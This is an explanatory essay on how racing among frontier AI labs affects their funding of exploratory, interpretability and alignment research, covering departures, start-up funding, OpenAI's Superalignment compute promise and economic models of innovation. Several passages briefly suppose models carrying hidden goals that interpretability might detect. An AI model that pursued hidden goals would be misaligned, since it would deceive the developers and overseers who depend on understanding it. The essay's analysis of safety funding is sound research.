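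LeCun thinks today's models generate content well but lack the grounding, grasp of cause and effect, and reliability that real-world tasks require. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment instead of which word comes next in a text. Meta said it planned to partner with the company, an arrangement that would give Meta some access to the research without taking chips or staff away from its main models. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Meta still spent heavily to recruit researchers for Wang's division, though several soon left.

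In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a team whose members had helped invent the transformer. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said one focused team backed by the company's computing resources would significantly speed up progress. The merger may have reduced duplicated work but, based on Letina's model, it could also have reduced the number of approaches Google tried.

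Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in a December 2025 podcast that about half of the lab's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, although "innovation" could include many improvements to existing models. The lab has also tested at least one alternative to the way nearly all frontier models write text, which is one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, starts with noise and refines a whole block of text at once.

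Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts more than 40 former DeepMind staff who have founded new labs, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. They may have left because DeepMind no longer supported their ideas. But DeepMind also spent a decade hiring people to work on long-shot projects such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and people who like such projects are more likely to start companies.

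Two other departures from Google are not evidence that exploration is leaving the frontier labs, because both researchers joined direct rivals with frontier models of their own. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that in 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, left for OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

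### A dispute at OpenAI

When Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, he told his team that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He had joined in 2019, when the company had about 30 employees. In Core Memory's interview *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, he said he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk work there as the company changed.

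The disagreement may have been between two research programmes rather than between research and products. Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving, sources say* cites a Wired report that OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction. A lab with limited chips has to turn down some serious proposals, and the people who made them tend to see this as a loss of ambition.

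OpenAI denies that it has turned away from long-term work. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the Financial Times that foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Chen and Tworek could both be right if "foundational research" covers most of the experiments in Epoch AI's estimate. It could then use most of OpenAI's compute while a proposal for an entirely new architecture gets very little.

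Tworek's own case also suggests that short deadlines don't always discourage exploration. He thinks artificial general intelligence will probably arrive by 2029, The Decoder reports, which leaves little time for slow research. He used to think that scaling up reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, would be enough, but it proved less powerful than he had expected. He now considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces, and he has founded Core Automation, a start-up that works on it. As in the two-project race, someone who thinks that only a new method can win has a reason to work on it even with little time left.

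### Money for other methods

Core Automation belongs to a wave of research-led start-ups that began with Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced in June 2024. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 of these start-ups, with $40 billion in total funding. Investors often commit very large sums before the companies have anything to sell. The table lists four of the start-ups. The figure for Ineffable Intelligence comes from TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026), Periodic Labs announced its own figure, and the other two come from Radical Ventures.

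| Start-up | Where founders worked | Area of research | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | Superintelligence, by methods it has not made public | $1 billion within four months |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | Learning from experience instead of human-made data | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Meta | World models | At least $1 billion |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Automated laboratories for physical experiments | $300 million |

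Other start-ups work on text diffusion or energy-based models. An energy-based model scores a whole candidate solution by how well it satisfies a set of constraints, then searches for the solution with the best score. Supporters think this works better than writing one token at a time when answers must be verifiably correct.

Only part of the $40 billion is going to new paradigms. Periodic Labs, for example, automates scientific experiments, which may not require a new kind of model, and other companies in the group design chips or study biology. About $15 billion has gone to start-ups pursuing general intelligence. Some of these were founded by former employees of frontier labs and may use much the same methods as those labs.

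Investors have a financial interest in the claim that big labs have become too narrow. Radical Ventures, for example, owns stakes in many of the companies it counts, including Periodic Labs, and those stakes become more valuable if people believe that the large labs have not explored important ideas. TechCentral.ie reports that investors value founders who have seen where established labs fail to innovate, and adds that commercial goals at large labs can limit researchers' freedom. The investments are better evidence than these explanations, but they show only that investors will fund other methods, not that the frontier labs refused to.

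Radical Ventures also describes a bet that resembles a winner-take-all contest. Most of the start-ups will never reach the frontier, but one that does could repay the investment in all the others. Investors who expect an enormous prize therefore have a reason to fund long shots, as do labs that are far behind. Belief in a large prize gap could lead to less exploration at a leading lab and more elsewhere.

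### Has exploration shrunk or moved?

The start-ups have raised large sums, but far less than the frontier labs, whose total funding Radical Ventures puts at nearly $400 billion. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in a single round in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), three times what all the start-ups have raised. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has also committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. At that rate, the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised would pay for about eight days of OpenAI's computing.

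But most of OpenAI's computing is not exploratory. If the start-ups pursuing general intelligence spent their $15 billion over three years, they would spend $5 billion a year, or about a quarter of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025. Together they would spend more on new methods than OpenAI does, unless OpenAI devotes at least a quarter of its research budget to such methods. If OpenAI's share is closer to 5 percent, the start-ups would spend about five times as much as OpenAI.

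So exploration has probably grown in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of all AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, and the new start-ups raised about seven times that in a single year, but scaling has grown even faster. Whether racing reduces exploration therefore depends on the measure. The start-ups may have made up for whatever the labs cut in the number of new ideas that get a serious trial. Exploration's share of resources is more relevant to how likely the industry is to move away from language models, because a new method has to compete with one that improves every few months.

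Researchers who leave a frontier lab for a start-up may also be unable to test whether a method that works in a small model works in a large one. Radical Ventures says that guaranteed multi-year access to chips has become a tighter constraint than money. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is the most active investor in these start-ups.

Some of the people who left have already gone back. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues, but Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and called the pay packages on offer "insane". Fortune also suggests limited access to compute may have contributed. Zoph has since left OpenAI again.

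Lilian Weng later became the fourth co-founder to leave the lab within a year. Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Research on recursive self-improvement is uncertain, so her return would not necessarily reduce exploration. But a lab in a race has more reason to fund this kind of exploration than any other, because success would speed up everything else it does.

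Belief in decisive advantage may influence researchers as well as budgets. Axios reports that many people in the industry think models will soon start improving themselves, and that top researchers consider each company's chances of leading the field when they choose where to work. Someone who expects the leaders to pull away for good has little reason to work at a small company with an unusual idea. The belief could therefore lead researchers to leave start-ups even while it attracts investors to them.

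Large companies can also wait for a start-up to prove an idea, then buy the start-up or hire its staff. Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another author of the transformer paper, and Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and some of his colleagues from the start-up Character.AI. This lets a large company avoid paying for most of the failures. But it is risky for a lab that believes in decisive advantage, because a rival could buy the start-up first or the start-up could keep its discovery to itself.

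### Reasoning models

Reasoning models began as an uncertain project at OpenAI, which funded the work while competing at the frontier. Tworek worked on the project as its name changed from Q* to Strawberry to o1. ChatGPT had been on the market for almost two years when o1 came out, so OpenAI was under pressure from customers and rivals during much of the work.

OpenAI made o1 by training an ordinary language model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes out intermediate steps as it attempts a problem, and training strengthens whatever tends to lead to good answers. The model learned to check its work, try another approach when one failed, and improve its answers by working for longer. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, the company's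 standard model at the time.

Unlike a new architecture, the project could start from a model that OpenAI had already paid to train. In its estimates for 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the final training of the reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much compute as training the underlying models did. This range excludes earlier experiments, but a new architecture would need both experiments and a training run from scratch.

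As in the blood cancer trials, researchers could also tell whether the method was working long before there was a product, because a program can check answers to mathematics problems or run code. OpenAI could also keep the details private. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, although DeepSeek still caught up within months.

Judged by the four properties of exploratory research, this project was uncertain and unusual, but it gave quick feedback and didn't immediately help rivals. Race models predict that a lab will fund such work. The case is therefore strong evidence that racing labs don't avoid all exploration, but much weaker evidence that they will fund a method that needs five years of work before anyone can tell whether it is good.

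Once reasoning training worked, OpenAI scaled it up. Each new generation of GPT had historically used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but Epoch AI identifies GPT-5 as an exception. It used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, partly because extra reasoning training had become a better use of chips than a bigger base model. Rivals adopted reasoning too, and within about a year every frontier lab was refining what had been an experimental method. Tworek's success with reasoning did not get him the resources for his next idea.

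Scaling was also once an uncertain bet. Radical Ventures recounts that OpenAI, after a few years of broader exploration, committed to making transformers larger when few people expected that to work. OpenAI had little revenue at the time and no popular product that needed the same chips. Today it has far more to lose by diverting resources, but it can also afford much larger experiments. One percent of its 2026 compute budget is about $500 million, roughly what it spent on all its final training runs in 2024.

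## How labs fund interpretability and alignment research

OpenAI could sell its reasoning models while keeping the method secret. Interpretability and much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, usually give a lab less to sell. Rivals can use whatever a lab publishes, and much of the benefit is avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone. But some of the work also improves products, and labs have ordinary commercial reasons to pay for that part.

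### Which safety research pays for itself

Trout argues that competition should encourage a good deal of safety research on frequent, visible faults. A chatbot that invents company policies drives customers away, so a lab that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. One example of such research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which labs have extensively refined. People compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.

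Rare catastrophes are different because a lab can't easily show customers that it has prevented something that has never happened, and the benefit may come too late for a start-up that has to raise its revenue this year. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of such research included common, less serious problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted a higher priority but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey measured opinion, not spending, so it is weak evidence about budgets.

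Interpretability belongs partly to both groups because researchers could use the same tools to find out why a model gives the false answers customers complain about, or to check it for hidden goals, which customers don't complain about.

Labs have some reason to share safety methods, because a disaster would harm them all. Suppose three labs each create a third of the danger, and one of them finds a method that halves the danger from any model. The total danger falls by a sixth if only that lab uses the method and by half if all three do, so publishing makes the discoverer much safer too. But the method might also save rivals six months of work before their next release. A leading lab also gains little from making a rival's victory safe if it considers that victory nearly as bad as a disaster, as teams with high enmity do in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

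A shared reputation can lead companies to hide problems as well as fix them. Trout writes that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that the public would judge them all by the worst of them, and over time they built an unusually effective system for policing one another. They also pressed the owner of the damaged plant to settle a lawsuit against the plant's manufacturer once embarrassing information began to come out.

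### When rivals can use the results

The best evidence on how firms respond to spillovers comes from outside AI. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) followed 3,807 American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015. They matched the firms to about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents, and treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the invention had used the research. They measured a firm's use of its own research by citations from its own patents, and spillovers to rivals by citations from other firms' patents, giving more weight to firms that sold similar products.

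Firms went on to publish more when they used their own research and less when rivals used it. Each additional citation from a rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and each additional citation from the firm's own patents with about 0.33 more, so roughly 0.64 internal citations offset one rival citation. For the firm's stock market value, the figure was 0.63.

A promising field attracts both a firm and its rivals, which could hide the harm from spillovers. To reduce this problem, Arora and colleagues used differences in state tax credits, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the science. They still don't claim to have shown causation.

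Most outside use did little harm to the firms that published. Firms with cited papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other firms' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting by how closely the firms competed. Frontier labs may be harmed more, because the companies best equipped to use a paper about very large models are the other frontier labs. A firm also can't easily publish only what is useless to others, because research it uses itself tends to be used by others too. Papers cited by a firm's own patents received 1.1 outside citations on average, compared with 0.1 for its other papers.

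In the final version of the paper, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) add that firms are likely to devote a smaller share of R&D to research as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science. Belief in decisive advantage should make a lab more sensitive to this.

But they measure research by counting papers, so a firm that closed its laboratory would look the same in their data as one that continued its research in secret. This matters for AI labs because belief in decisive advantage directly affects a lab's decision to publish, but only indirectly affects its decision to do the research.

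Suppose a project costs a lab 10, and using the results in its own models is worth 8. Publishing them gains the lab another 5 by attracting recruits, improving its reputation and making rivals' models safer, but loses it 1 by helping those rivals compete. The project is then worth 12, more than it costs, so the lab runs it and publishes. If the lab's leaders become convinced that one lab will win everything, they may put the loss from helping rivals at 6. The lab will then no longer publish, and since the unpublished results are worth only 8, it will cancel the project. If the results were worth 12 in its own models, the lab would stop publishing but continue the work.

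Racing should therefore lead labs to keep useful research secret and stop research that is valuable mainly when shared. Google DeepMind seems to have applied this distinction to its publications in 2025. The Financial Times reported in April that the lab had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A few days earlier, its interpretability researchers had published a frank account of their disappointing results.

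Labs can also share with one another without publishing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways, including testing each other's models, exchanging alignment methods and pooling compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law deters such arrangements even where they would probably be legal. Still, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could keep a careful lab from losing ground to a careless one, but they don't by themselves fund research.

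### Hidden failures

Labs also learn which methods don't work, and they have even less reason to publish that. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research that may be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end can switch to a safer, less valuable line. Successes are public, but neither firm can see the other's failures or which line it is working on. The first firm to succeed takes the whole reward.

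A firm that finds a dead end keeps it secret so that its rival will waste time on the risky line while it works on the safe one. A rival's silence is then discouraging, because the rival would have announced a success but not a dead end. Suppose a method has a 50 percent chance of being good, and each of two labs has a 5 percent chance a month of finding out. After a year of silence from the other lab, a lab that has found nothing should lower its estimate to about 35 percent, and after two years to about 23 percent, leaving aside any news from the safe line. It may therefore abandon a method that works. If labs also announced their dead ends, silence would mean only that nobody had finished yet, and the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

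Competition in this model is wasteful because firms repeat each other's failures and give up too early on good ideas. Only the less productive firm gives up too early. Akcigit and Liu propose a third party that collects payments from the firms and rewards them for revealing dead ends.

Firms in the model hide their failures as soon as the safe line has any value, so ordinary competition can explain secrecy without a more extreme belief about winning. The incentive to hide failures is also weaker in interpretability than in research on new architectures, because a lab gains little in the race when a rival's interpretability team wastes a year. If the wasted year leaves the rival's models more dangerous, everyone is worse off.

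### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was the largest public commitment any frontier lab had made to such research, and OpenAI made it because it thought the stakes were extraordinarily high.

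OpenAI's promise was smaller and vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023, not compute it acquired later. If OpenAI had spread that amount evenly over four years while its total compute doubled every year, the team would have received 5 percent of the total in the first year and about 0.6 percent in the fourth. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

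About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. The sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests, which held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that the team received 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. That could have been consistent with the promise if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

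The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said it had existed from the beginning. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work needed to keep improving, and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

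These accounts describe office politics, pressure to release products, and a preference for work with quick feedback. None of them mentions a lead that rivals could never close. March would expect the preference for quick feedback even without a race, but a lab in a hurry would also choose such work. The episode is strong evidence that a belief in high stakes can lead a lab to make a large promise without funding it.

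### What outsiders can count

Staff numbers are the easiest measure of safety funding to find, but they are one of the worst. The 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team made up about 3 percent of the roughly 770 the company had employed in late 2023, but people on other teams also worked on safety. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left in 2024, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated that the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

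Later reorganisations made safety staff harder to count. According to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, OpenAI formed a Mission Alignment group in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026, moving its six members into research and product teams. In July the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, became the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. Mark Chen then put the safety teams under a vice president for both research and safety, so that the teams could influence decisions about models earlier. He said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. A headcount doesn't measure whether people spread across product teams have more influence or less time for long projects.

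Publication counts are also an imperfect measure of funding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That count gives a short experiment the same weight as a two-year programme, and it leaves out unpublished work. If racing leads labs to publish less, the count will fall even if they do just as much research.

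Compute is a better measure, but only Anthropic has recently disclosed its safety share. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research carried out by AI took about 12 percent. That week may not be typical, since a large training run can shrink every other share, and the estimate depends on Anthropic's own definition of safety work.

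Even a small share of Anthropic's compute costs a lot of money. If half of the $9.9 billion that the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million in three months. At that rate, a year of safety compute would cost more than twice what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. Half is an assumption, but if only a quarter went to research, a year of safety compute would still cost around $600 million.

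Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace. This implies that its rivals' actions affect how it divides its chips. Any competitive lab might say the same, so the statement doesn't show whether Anthropic fears a permanent defeat or a short-term setback.

Comparable figures from every lab would help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing jobs and publish how much compute goes to each purpose. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute. They think a lab could cheat a simple version of the scheme, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. Auditors could then easily detect a drop from 66 to 20 percent,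 but they could not reliably check a safety budget as small as Anthropic's, especially since the same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities.

### Interpretability programmes

Anthropic's interpretability programme is among the best known, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he funds it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). The essay describes a race between understanding models and making them more intelligent. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Because he expected to have little time, he spent more on slow research, although the break-even rule for exploration would suggest spending less. That rule counts only progress in the race between labs, whereas Amodei wanted the results because he considered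 it unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding them.

He also gave competitors a commercial reason to follow. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions, and that rivals who didn't like that should invest more themselves. To the extent that this works, racing encourages labs to fund interpretability. It would most likely benefit research that explains individual decisions to customers, and not necessarily research that looks for hidden goals.

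Much of the field's effort went into a problem with neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers couldn't interpret a model one neuron at a time. Anthropic and others trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into a much larger number of "features", few of which are active at once. In 2024 Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from one of its commercial models. The technique is expensive. Google DeepMind released a public set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models that year, using about 15 percent as much compute as it took to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

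In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It had tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier that is trained directly on the model's activations and needs much less compute, did better. The team said that after so much investment it would have expected clearer practical benefits by then, and it turned to other methods.

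The stated reasons are scientific, and the evidence supports them. A lab in no hurry might still have continued, because a technique can perform worse than a simple one for years before it becomes useful. By judging the technique on practical tasks, the team favored research with early signs of success, as a lab short of time should. But it disclosed the dead end. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm in a winner-take-all contest would have kept quiet and let Anthropic continue. Google DeepMind apparently saw no worthwhile advantage in letting a rival waste effort on interpretability research.

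Anthropic has since changed direction too. Its paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A month earlier, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had argued that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. If these results hold for the largest models, researchers could skip an expensive step, and a lab with a short horizon would have more reason to fund the work. Both organisations published, so each could check its findings against the other's.

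OpenAI also continued interpretability research after it disbanded the Superalignment team. In November 2025 its researchers described training small language models with most of their internal connections set to zero, which made it easier to trace how the models performed simple tasks. The approach was far too inefficient for a frontier model. Under the simple argument about racing, a lab would drop this kind of slow, public work, though this project probably cost very little.

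Some of this research happens outside the frontier labs. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, which suggests that investors see interpretability as a separate business. Governments fund research with less commercial appeal. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. Together the two programmes cost about $100 million over several years, perhaps a third of what Anthropic spends on safety compute in a quarter.

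Trout supports public grants for exploratory safety research, but also proposes requiring labs to buy catastrophe insurance from a single insurer, which they might own jointly. Because the insurer would pay for disasters at any of the labs, it would gain much of the benefit of research that all of them could use. Trout expects it to fund tests for dangerous capabilities and perhaps interpretability research, but not speculative work on building safer AI from scratch, which wouldn't make the models it already insures any safer.

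### Whether racing starves the research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race damages safety research in three ways. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Competition also encourages labs to assign both their people and their AI systems to building the next model. Finally, much safety research consists of tests for whether a model is becoming dangerous, which are of little use to a lab that won't stop if it is. Likewise, using interpretability to find a hidden goal in a model is of little use if the lab releases the model anyway.

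Labs often reply that they must be at the frontier to do this research well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they fairly summarize the argument that results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones, so researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the research. The Superalignment team's best-known experiment, for example, was possible only with access to GPT-4. In December 2023 the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4's training, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves.

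Other work doesn't need a frontier model. Google DeepMind's public autoencoders and Cammarata's study of neurons both used open models that outsiders can download. When a question does require a frontier model, a lab can give outsiders access to one, as Anthropic plans to do for independent evaluators. A lab six months behind the leader also has models nearly as informative as the leader's. The need for frontier models therefore gives a lab good reason to stay close to the frontier but little reason to seek a decisive lead. It also doesn't determine how much a lab will spend on safety once it gets there.

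A stronger reply is that racing brings in so much money that funding for safety research grows even as its share of the budget shrinks. In the following made-up example, a race triples a lab's research budget, halves the share that goes to safety and doubles the speed of progress.

| | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget per year | 100 | 300 |
| Share for safety | 10% | 5% |
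| Safety spending per year | 10 | 15 |
| Time between capability levels | 12 months | 6 months |
| Safety spending per capability level | 10 | 7.5 |

Under the race, safety research gets a smaller share of the budget but more money each year. The danger may depend more on how much safety work is done before the next level of capability arrives (the last row), and the race reduces that amount. If the race had quadrupled the budget instead of tripling it, spending per level would have been the same in both columns. Even then, more money couldn't shorten some delays, such as waiting for the result of one experiment before designing the next.

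Competition for researchers can also raise safety budgets. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers, and cites an OpenAI investor who says chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. The more a lab wants to win, the more it needs these researchers. But a lab can satisfy some of them by supporting regulation or dropping a political donation, as OpenAI did, without giving safety teams any more chips.

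Extra safety research does not have to slow a lab's capability progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the compute from capability research with taking it from customers. If it comes from customers, each new level of capability in the model arrives on the same date as before. When most of the extra safety work is done early, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under milder assumptions. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

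Gan also finds that promising a fixed share in advance has little downside, even before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. Interpretability research might do so, which makes a rigid promise like OpenAI's riskier for it than for work that only makes models safer.

A leader who believes in decisive advantage could therefore fund much more safety research without slowing the lab's AI development. But the model assumes that the lab's chip supply is already committed, whereas a real lab that turned customers away would have less money to buy chips the following year.

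## Separating belief in decisive advantage from other causes

Microsoft folded its exploratory group into a division devoted to scaling, OpenAI turned down Tworek's requests, and Meta cut jobs at FAIR. Belief in decisive advantage could explain all three decisions, but so could more ordinary motives. A lab can narrow its research even if nobody there expects any lead to last.

### Four other explanations

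Returns to scale are easier to forecast than returns to research, as even Langford accepts. A company that orders chips years ahead has to tell its board roughly what the chips will achieve, and it can do that for a larger version of a known model. Langford adds that when a company only scales, most of the effort goes into getting and refining data, which is very different from his group's work.

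Investors also want revenue soon. A start-up that must raise money next year can show them a better chatbot by then, but probably not a finished new architecture. It would face this pressure even in an industry where no company kept the lead for long.

A lab may also narrow its research portfolio because testing ideas costs too much. Langford's group was often badly short of compute, and a new idea convinces people only if it beats a strong existing model. But higher costs narrow the portfolio only if they grow faster than the research budget. If a convincing test costs 1 percent of a frontier training run, and both the run and the budget grow tenfold, the lab can afford as many tests as before. Costs could outpace the budget if, for example, ideas that work in small models keep failing in large ones.

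Managers may also think the alternatives won't work. Langford, citing the ByteDance experiments, asks what it would be worth to halve the cost of training and running models in an industry with investments approaching a trillion dollars. For a lab that spends $50 billion a year on compute, about what OpenAI has committed for 2026, the saving could reach $25 billion a year. With a 1 percent chance of success, the expected saving in one year would cover a $250 million test. A manager who has the chips and still refuses to run the test presumably thinks the chance is lower or doubts that the lab could switch designs cheaply, and could hold either opinion regardless of who they think will win the race.

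| Explanation | What it predicts that belief in decisive advantage does not |
|---|---|
| Returns to scale are more predictable | A company with no ambition to win still prefers scaling, and explores more once scaling stops giving predictable gains |
| Customers and investors want revenue soon | Labs with nothing to sell explore more, however much they want to win |
| Tests cost too much | A lab that gets more chips tests more ideas, though its leaders' views haven't changed |
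| Managers think the alternatives won't work | Labs refuse even quick, cheap tests, but adopt an idea once somebody else shows that it works |

If belief in decisive advantage has its own effect on funding, then of two labs with the same customers, chips and scientific opinions, a lab that expects the winner to keep its lead should cut slow work more sharply than one that doesn't as the expected date of victory approaches. Nobody has found a pair of labs that match in these ways and differ only in that belief.

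The belief can also affect funding through the other causes. Investors who expect a single winner pay for larger training runs, which raise the cost of a convincing test, and the lab then drops ideas it can't afford to try. Researchers who compared only labs with equal testing costs would miss this part of the belief's effect, but if they ignored testing costs, they might overestimate the effect.

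### How product competition affects innovation

Researchers have far more evidence about ordinary competition for customers than about races for a final prize. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how little firms earned above their costs, on a scale where 1 means that prices only just cover costs. Innovation rose with competition up to about 0.95, where firms kept about 5 percent of sales as profit, and then fell. The relationship kept this inverted-U shape when the study used privatisations, European market integration and the rulings of Britain's competition authority to allow for the effect of innovation on competition.

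Their explanation is a model in which two firms are either level or one step apart. A leader earns a profit of π a year and a follower earns nothing. Moving ahead gains a level firm a share Δ of that profit. If level firms collude fully, each already earns half of π, so Δ is one half. If they compete until neither earns anything, Δ is 1. A follower copies the leader at a rate h without spending money on research. Leaving discounting aside, a level firm chooses the discovery rate

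n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and the follower's own research adds

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

The next table shows this calculation for the illustrative values π = 0.5 and h = 0.3. Its last column includes steps that followers make by copying.

| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's discovery rate | Follower's discovery rate | Share of time with a leader | Steps forward per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
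| 0.5 (full collusion) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1 (no profit when level) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

Competition reduces what evenly matched firms earn without innovating, so they work harder to get ahead. It also reduces what a firm that is behind gains by catching up, so that firm tries less. As competition grows, the industry spends more of its time with one firm behind and discouraged, and total innovation eventually falls. The effect is small in this example.

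This model assumes that no firm can gain a decisive advantage. When a firm that is one step ahead advances again, its follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step. The leader gains nothing from more research and does none. In the worked example, a lead lasts between 1.5 and 1.9 years on average. The inverted U therefore describes firms that can always catch up, whereas lab leaders who believe in decisive advantage expect catching up to become impossible.

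The results change when the gap between firms can grow beyond one step. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews later work, including a model by Hashmi that allows this. Innovation can then rise with competition, fall with it or follow an inverted U, depending on how close the firms are. Hashmi found that innovation fell with competition in American data, while other researchers found that it rose in Spain. Griffith and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is positive more often than negative. Their assessment is not entirely independent, because Griffith helped write the original paper.

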